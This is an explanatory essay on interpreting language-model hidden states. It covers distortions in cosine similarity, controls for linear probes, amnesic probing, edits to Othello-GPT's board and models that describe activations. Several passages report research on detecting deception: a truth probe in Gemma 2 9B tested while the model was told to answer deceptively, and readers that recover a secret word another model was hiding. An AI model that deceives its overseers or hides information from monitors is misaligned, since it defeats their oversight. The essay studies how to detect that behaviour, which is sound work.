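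Suppose "river" is (0, 2) and "savings" is (2, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. If both vectors gain a third component of 10, it rises to 100/104, or 0.96. A constant component raises every score, but the other components still determine which pairs are closest. The scores are distorted more if the third component is 10 for some tokens and −10 for others, because they then depend almost entirely on whether its signs match. In BERT's next-to-last layer, removing one component left scores that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Ethayarajh's baseline can't correct this distortion, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order.

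The dominant components mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these components to zero in the last layer, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed, though BERT's changed more. A similarity score can therefore depend mainly on components that have little effect on the model's predictions.

The most reliable remedy they found was to standardize each component:

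z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are that component's mean and standard deviation over many tokens. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of word pairs in all but the early layers of BERT. Late layers did about as well as middle ones, so some of the apparent decline in late layers came from the measure. But the tests covered only small models, and they averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 sentences. They therefore concern a word's general meaning more than its sense in one sentence.

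### Two senses of the same word

Ambiguous words provide a more direct test of context. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, put such words into pairs of sentences, one for each sense, and gave them to three models. Some were homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, such as "bank". Others had gained a newer sense, such as "mouse". At each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two vectors, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. For homonyms, the distances were:

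| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors for the two senses moved apart and then partly converged, although in Qwen the distance rose again to 0.50 in the last layer. The next-token predictions that Scott and colleagues obtained with the logit lens kept diverging. They concluded that late layers preserve the difference between senses in a form that cosine similarity doesn't fully capture. Search systems that compare late-layer vectors could therefore miss distinctions that the model makes.

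This pattern makes sense because the final vector at "bank" is used to score the tokens that could follow, so by then it may describe the next word more than the bank. Suppose that the vectors in a middle layer are (1.5, 2.5) after "river" and (2.5, 1.5) after "savings". In a late layer they are (1, 4, 10) and (4, 1, 10), where the third component stands for "a noun comes next" and raises the scores of "water" and "account" equally. The cosine distance falls from 0.12 to 0.08 because both vectors now have the same large third component. Yet the KL divergence between the predictions rises from 0.46 to 2.7, because the gap between the first two components of each vector has grown from 1 to 3.

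By the same reasoning, the vectors for two occurrences of "bank" with the same meaning could be far apart if one is likely to end its sentence and the other to begin a longer phrase.

Scott and colleagues used raw cosine distances without correcting for anisotropy. This matters most for GPT-2, where Ethayarajh found that the vectors for random words rapidly get closer together from layer 8 onwards, roughly where the two senses converge. The result for the other two models looks more reliable, because Scott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues that corrected for anisotropy and still found a rise and a late fall in the Llama and Qwen families.

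### Whether the distances measure sense

All three models have a causal mask, so only the words before "bank" can affect its vector. In the test sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", the only earlier word is "The". In the paired sentence, "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", the vector can reflect "I need to go to the" but not "deposit money". The distance between the two vectors therefore can't come from "river" or "deposit money", the words that tell a reader which kind of bank is meant.

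In a few pairs, the sentences are identical up to the ambiguous word. All three models' test sets included "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", along with a similar pair about a cast. The vectors at "pen" must be identical at every layer, so these pairs can only add zeros to the results.

Many other pairs have a clue in the right place, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". But "bear" is a noun in one and a verb in the other, and in some pairs, such as the one about the bank, the ambiguous word also appears at different positions. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* that results from causal models need a control for a word's position, because a word near the start of a sentence has less context. The problem is smaller in bidirectional models.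 Storer and Zimmerman (2026) track in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* how a token's vector in RoBERTa, a bidirectional relative of BERT, shifts as each later word is added to the sentence.

Scott and colleagues ran a control for word order, in Llama only. They measured the distance between a word's vectors in two sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, well below the homonyms' 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48, so word order alone can't explain the size of the homonym distances. But the control distances also rise and then fall. From the middle to the late layers they fall by about 15%, compared with 12% for the homonyms, so the late convergence may have little to do with ambiguity.

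The control is also easier than it should be, because its two sentences contain the same words, while the sentences in most homonym pairs contain different words. A closer comparison would put an unambiguous word into the same contexts, such as "the steep road" and "the local road" alongside "the steep bank" and "the local bank".

The growing gap between predictions has a problem too, because part of it may reflect only the length of the hidden states. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence for homonyms rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 and then 16.5. With natural logarithms, 16.5 means that a token the model expects after one sense is typically more than ten million times less probable after the other. Real predictions rarely differ by that much, and Scott and colleagues had required a divergence of only 0.5 to accept a sentence pair. They describe multiplying hidden states directly by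 the unembedding and do not mention normalization. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, and longer vectors give more extreme predictions. For example, making the vectors (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5) four times as long leaves their cosine similarity at 0.88 but raises the KL divergence from 0.46 to 3.9.

### What late-layer patching adds

Scott and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the late vectors still matter. They patched the vector at the ambiguous word, one layer at a time, and compared the ten most probable next tokens with those of the source sentence. The sentences had to have matching positions, and most of them put the clue first, as in "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".

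For homonyms, 23–34% of the top ten tokens matched the source when the patch was in an early layer, 66–79% when it was in a middle layer, and 95–97% when it was in a late one. The late result follows almost entirely from the architecture. The model computes the prediction at "bank" from the vector at "bank", so a patch after the last layer has to transfer the whole prediction, and a patch slightly earlier leaves only a few layers that could change it.

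The middle layers are more informative. A match of around 70% means the vector at "bank" already contains much of the relevant context, even though many layers could still add more from the surrounding words. Even in these layers, the patch transfers everything in the vector, including grammar and other clues to the next word, so the experiment doesn't separate these from the word's sense.

### Sentences that share words but not meaning

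For whole sentences, the question is whether vectors reflect meaning or just wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with triplets like this one:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. |
| Paraphrase | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
| Distractor | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. |

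A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

d(original, paraphrase) < min(d(original, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor))

If the three distances were random, a layer would pass one time in three. Rizwan and colleagues represented each sentence by either the average of its token vectors or the vector of its last token, and rescaled the vectors to equal length so that distance depended only on the angle between them. They used 4,752 triplets made from image captions and 125,000 comparisons based on statements of fact. They tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two models trained to produce embeddings.

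Some distractors only rearrange the original's words. For example, "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" becomes "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The two sentences contain the same words, so the averages of their initial embeddings are identical, and the test is impossible to pass before attention brings in word order. Later layers have to separate these two sentences by more than the difference in wording separates the original from its paraphrase.

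In every layer, texts that shared words often had closer vectors than texts that shared a meaning, although this happened less in the later layers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, helped mainly in the second half of the network. The embedding models were almost perfect on the statements of fact, where the distractor usually names a different person or place. They did much worse on captions that differed only in an attribute or a relation, such as whether a pizza box was open or closed.

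The vectors may still encode the difference between "inside" and "outside" in a form that a later layer can easily use, but that difference may be too small to outweigh everything the two sentences share.

### The dip in the middle

Success with averaged vectors fell about 40 to 60% of the way through the models, then recovered. In the same region, linear probes were least accurate at identifying the input token, and scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity on a standard set of embedding tasks also dipped. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that these layers have suppressed the wording before the model has fully organized the meaning. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always in the last one.

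This seems to contradict Skean and colleagues, who found that middle layers represent text best, and Odonnat and colleagues, who placed the best layer to read from at 50 to 70% of the network's depth. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Sorting messages by topic doesn't require distinguishing a motorcycle inside a building from one outside, so a layer can be excellent for sorting and poor for making that distinction. But this can't explain why Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in classification as well.

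Averaging may explain part of the rest. Odonnat and colleagues left the start-of-text marker out of their averages, while Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages every token in the input. If the average includes the marker, the marker's very long vector dominates the average's direction in the middle layers. After rescaling, the small differences that remain depend on the sum of the other vectors instead of their average, which pushes texts of different lengths apart. The motorcycle distractor has eight words, like the original, but the paraphrase has six.

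This explanation would fit the results for the last token's vector, which involves no averaging and mostly levelled off or improved slowly over the same layers. But it can't be the whole explanation. Rizwan and colleagues report a similar dip in a model with full attention whose entropy stayed roughly constant, which would be unexpected if a single long vector had dominated. The peaks that others found at 60 or 70% of the depth may also lie just beyond the dip. Settling the question would require running the same tasks on the same models with and without the start marker.

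### Where cosine similarity is still useful

Cosine similarity works best for ranking texts that differ in subject, using a model trained for that purpose. Confusing "inside" with "outside" is tolerable in a search for documents about motorcycles, but not in a check of whether a summary is accurate. Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore, which rates summaries by the similarity of their contextual vectors, on the original summaries of news articles and on misleading texts written to share many words with them. The misleading text scored at least as high as the original summary 64% of the time.

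Anyone who compares vectors from an ordinary language model should first standardize each component, using its mean and standard deviation in that layer on similar text. Subtracting the mean alone is not enough when a dominant component varies widely, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. They also tried comparing the ranks of the components instead of their values, which usually helped less but requires no statistics from other texts.

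Standardizing also removes differences in the scale of individual components, which can change cosine similarities without changing a model's predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), cited by Scott and colleagues, argue that cosine similarities can be arbitrary because they depend on how a model was regularized during training. In the one-layer "bank" model, where the final vectors are (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), halving the first component of every final vector and doubling the first component of every unembedding vector leaves all the predictions unchanged. But the cosine similarity of the two "bank" vectors rises from 0.88 to 0.92. Standardizing does not remove differences in how a model mixes components.

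A score also needs something to compare it with. For word senses, Marques and colleagues recommend comparing groups of occurrences with the silhouette coefficient:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette coefficient of one occurrence of a word is s = (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average cosine distance from other occurrences in the same subject area and b is its average distance from occurrences in another area. If "current" in an article on electricity has an average distance of 0.10 from other uses in articles on electricity and 0.15 from uses in articles on finance, s is 0.33. Unlike a raw distance, the coefficient stays the same if crowding shrinks all the distances by the same factor. A few dominant components or differences in position can still distort it, so it works best on standardized vectors from sentences where the clue to the word's meaning comes before the word.

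For whole texts, a user can build triplets from material like that the system will handle. Each triplet contains a text, another with the same meaning, and a distractor. The user then counts how often the distractor scores as more similar to the first text than the true match does. If contracts that differ only by a "not" score as near duplicates, no similarity threshold will reliably separate them.

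## Whether the model uses what can be read from its vectors

A linear probe avoids many of the problems with cosine similarity, but even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property it detects. The probe may have learned to infer the property from other information in the vector. Or the vector may contain the property, but it may have no effect on the model's output.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

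A probe trained to identify parts of speech can do well by memorizing. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can tell which word a vector belongs to only needs to learn a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this a probe can do. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 that the real task uses, and kept that label the same in every sentence. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. Their measure is

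selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

They trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one learns arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's informal account of the method, compares the probed model to a camera. A network can learn to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to do so.

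Memorization can also distort comparisons between layers. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because individual words are easier to identify from its vectors.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so a probe that only memorized each word's label could solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random labels well enough to look like the least selective of those tested, although other evidence pointed to the opposite conclusion. A low selectivity score is a reason for caution, but it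 doesn't prove that a probe's accuracy is due entirely to its own learning.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

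A probe can also score well because the text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what a simple classifier achieves from surface features of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best that anything could achieve from the full input:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Only some well-known results pass this test. One set of probes identified a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's hidden states with 94 to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that used only short sequences of words or characters from the conversation reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these traits, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents them. The evidence is stronger for probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons between numbers,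 they judged whether Spanish–English translations were correct with 97% accuracy, while the text classifier dropped to 49%, about the same as guessing.

### Properties that are present but idle

Controls and floors can rule out a misleading probe, but they cannot show that the model uses the property the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense was constant and could not help with the task. Probes could still identify the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, roughly as well as in networks trained on mixed tenses.

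Most of that information came from the word embeddings, which the researchers had taken from an earlier system. With random starting embeddings, accuracy fell to a little over 60%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In a further test on artificial strings, a network retained information about a letter that the researchers had inserted at random and that was irrelevant to its task.

To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove it and see what happens. If a probe detects the property along a direction w, this formula removes that direction from a hidden state h:

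h_new = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the "bank" example, the direction (−1, 1) separates the two senses. Removing it turns both (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5) into (2, 2), so "water" and "account" become equally likely in both contexts. The model was evidently using this direction. Now suppose the vectors have a third component that is 1 when the sentence begins with a capital letter and 0 otherwise, and that the unembedding gives it zero weight. A probe could read this component perfectly, but removing it would not change any prediction.

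Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are some of the results for BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words:

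| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Type of name | 90.7% (86.1%) | 57.7% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Part of speech | 84.4% (31.8%) | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% (11.4%) | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

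Phrase boundaries and parts of speech are about equally easy to read from the vectors, but only parts of speech matter much to the prediction. The last row is inconclusive because Elazar and colleagues had to remove so many directions to erase grammatical relations that removing as many at random did just as much damage.

The table covers only the last step, from the final representation to a word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Even a small network can use a property in one place and not in another. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings such as "([{}])", where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing that information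 from the residual stream hardly affected accuracy.

The model's accuracy depended on where attention went. When the researchers stopped a closing bracket from attending to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection instead lowered it by 1.4 points. But intervening on the queries and keys showed that nesting depth probably does help attention find the right bracket. Removing depth only from the residual stream would not have revealed this.

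A failed probe is also poor evidence that a vector doesn't affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but the vectors no longer affected the answer.

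The gap between what can be read from a model's vectors and what the model uses varies between large language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for relations between a category and its members in four models. In two Llama models, reading the relation and editing it to change the output both worked fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but editing it had only a weak effect on the output.

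*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers applied the probe while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 sparse autoencoder features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly it affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

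The researchers then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%. The shared features had a larger effect partly because they were selected for their influence on the answer, so the weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False".

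### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

The clearest case of a model using what a probe reads comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the colour of every disc, which depends on all the moves so far.

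Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and it was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorized the games.

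They then trained probes to tell from a hidden state whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A small nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, but about 25% on an untrained copy of the network. This gap makes it unlikely that the probe was computing the board state by itself.

To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues changed it. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the hidden state until the probe reported a black disc there:

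x_new = x − α · ∂Loss(probe(x), edited board)/∂x

Here α sets the size of each step, and the loss measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted. They applied this update at the last position in several consecutive layers, because attention in later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. Then they had the model predict a move.

If the edited board had N legal moves, the researchers took the model's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second test, the edited boards were positions that can't occur in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have learned its responses to those boards by memorizing games in which they appeared.

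### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The model represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never got above 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

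The reason is the same as for the reviews with "good" and "not bad". Suppose one component of a vector is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another is 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black if the vector is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and white if it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours, although the first component alone separates "mine" from "yours". A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong property, even when the model represents a closely related one in a simple way.

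The new labels also made the board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream in each layer, instead of making many small adjustments guided by a nonlinear probe. When they changed a disc's owner, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

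Garg's floor suggests a different explanation for the earlier linear result. A simple classifier that uses who placed each disc, but doesn't compute which discs have changed colour, labels 80% of the squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe labelled 74% correctly, so its share recovered is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.3, which gives no evidence that the model tracks the changes. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which requires information about discs changing colour.

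### How coherent the model's board is

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual explanation of the model, which is that it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found an exception. From about the middle of the game, the logit lens often showed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probe first got the whole board right. They suggested that the model has a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves in late games, so it seems to use both methods.

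A good record of legal moves is also weaker evidence for a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that has no representation of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

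They proposed two tests that cover moves further ahead. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should find the continuations that are legal on only one of them. An Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games failed both. Some of that failure may arise because expert players avoid many legal moves, so a model that imitates them may give those moves very low probabilities even if it represents the board correctly. But Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe also did worse on their championship model, with an error rate of at least 9.4%, so its representation of the board was probably less accurate too.

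Vafa and colleagues found a more striking failure in models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn these models predicted was possible, and their hidden states seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

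*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for a world model by how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new information. Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which many different boards share. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the original claim in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

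These results are compatible because the studies test different things. The edits show, better than any probe could, that Othello-GPT uses its board to choose the next move. They don't show that the model relies on that board for every move, or that it would use it for a new task.

### Having a model put a hidden state into words

A probe can only give answers that the researcher has chosen in advance. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) instead have a model generate text describing its hidden states. They run the model on one text and save the hidden state at a chosen position and layer. They then run it on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is", replace the hidden state at X with the saved vector, and let the model continue. Kaplan and colleagues' test, in which they had a model write out a word twice, works the same way.

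With a prompt that asks for a description, Patchscopes can follow a name through the layers. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", the model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only in later layers Alexander. On 12 tasks of extracting a fact or a common-sense property, Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on six and about as well on five, without any training data. In another experiment, patching raised a model's accuracy on questions that require two facts in a row from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

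The answer can contain information that the vector didn't. If a vector for "France" replaces X in "The capital of X is", the model may write "Paris" even if the vector didn't contain the capital, because the remaining layers can look it up. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. The original text can affect the second run only through the vector, so the method shows what the model can work out from that vector using the remaining layers.

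Newer systems use models trained specifically to take in hidden states and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen and Chua (2025) fine-tuned such models in *Activation Oracles*. They found that the models could handle situations very unlike their training, and that more varied training data consistently improved them. In one demonstration, another model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The fine-tuned model identified both the goal of the game and the secret word, "tree", from that model's hidden states.

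A model trained to read vectors will give a fluent answer whether or not the vector supports it. To help catch invented answers, researchers can test this reader on a model that is hiding a secret word they already know. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the reader may get the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the hidden state and answering from that. In the Taboo game, for instance, a reader that reconstructed hints about leaves and branches could guess "tree" without any access to what the model was hiding.

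One control is a second reader that gets only the text. If it does as well, the hidden states have added nothing. Another is to swap in hidden states from an unrelated text while keeping the question the same. A reader that still answers "tree" is guessing from the question or giving a default answer it learned in training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to make the readers more reliable by training them on better conversations and giving them hidden states from several layers and positions at once. The paper predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task.

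### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

If hidden states can contain more than the model uses, a model may encode facts that it fails to state. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave this idea a precise definition. For a question with a set of right and wrong candidate answers, they measure knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

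K is calculated once for external knowledge and once for internal knowledge. External K is based on the probability that the model gives to each answer. Internal K is based on a probe that judges each answer from the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if internal K is higher.

Suppose a question has one right answer and four wrong ones. If the model's probabilities place the right answer above two of the wrong ones, external K is 2/4, or 0.5. If the probe places it above all four, internal K is 1. Across three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative average of 40%, as when external K is 0.5 and internal K is 0.7. In some cases, the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

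This limits attempts to improve a model by generating many answers and picking the best, since the right answer can't be picked if the model never generates it. But "knowledge" here means that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones when someone supplies them, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, for people as well as for models. The gap is evidence that the model has information it doesn't turn into answers. As with any probe result, we can't tell from it whether that information affects the model's behavior in some other way.

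### From "the vector contains X" to "the model acts on X"

A good probe result from one layer, with a control task and a floor, supports only the claim that a simple classifier can extract X at that layer and position in similar texts, and that the surface of the text doesn't explain why. Some philosophers would not call this a representation of X. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* cites recent arguments that a feature represents something only if it helps to cause the model's behaviour and explains why the model succeeds at its task.

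The best evidence that the model uses X comes from changing X to a different value and finding that the output changes as expected for the new value. The Othello edits are convincing because the rules of the game determine in advance which moves should appear. Removing X is a weaker test, since a worse output may only mean that the model has received a vector unlike any it normally handles. Random changes of the same size provide a comparison for both tests.

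The edit should also change X and as little else as possible. Patching the whole vector at "bank" changes too much. A change within the normal range is better evidence than an extreme one. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature far beyond that range showed that the feature can control what the model writes, but didn't show how much it contributes at ordinary strength.

If an edit has no effect, the model may still use X elsewhere. It may have used X in an earlier layer, or it may have a second copy of X at another position or a second method, like Othello-GPT's shortcut for late moves. Repeating the edit at several layers and positions, as Li and colleagues did across layers, reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that the model doesn't use X.

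How much of this testing a reading needs depends on its purpose. A probe meant only to warn that a model may be lying can rely on information the model never uses, as long as that information keeps appearing when the model lies. Someone who wants to stop the lying by editing the hidden states has to edit the features that produce it. With Gemma's truth probe, those were mostly not the features the probe weighted most heavily.
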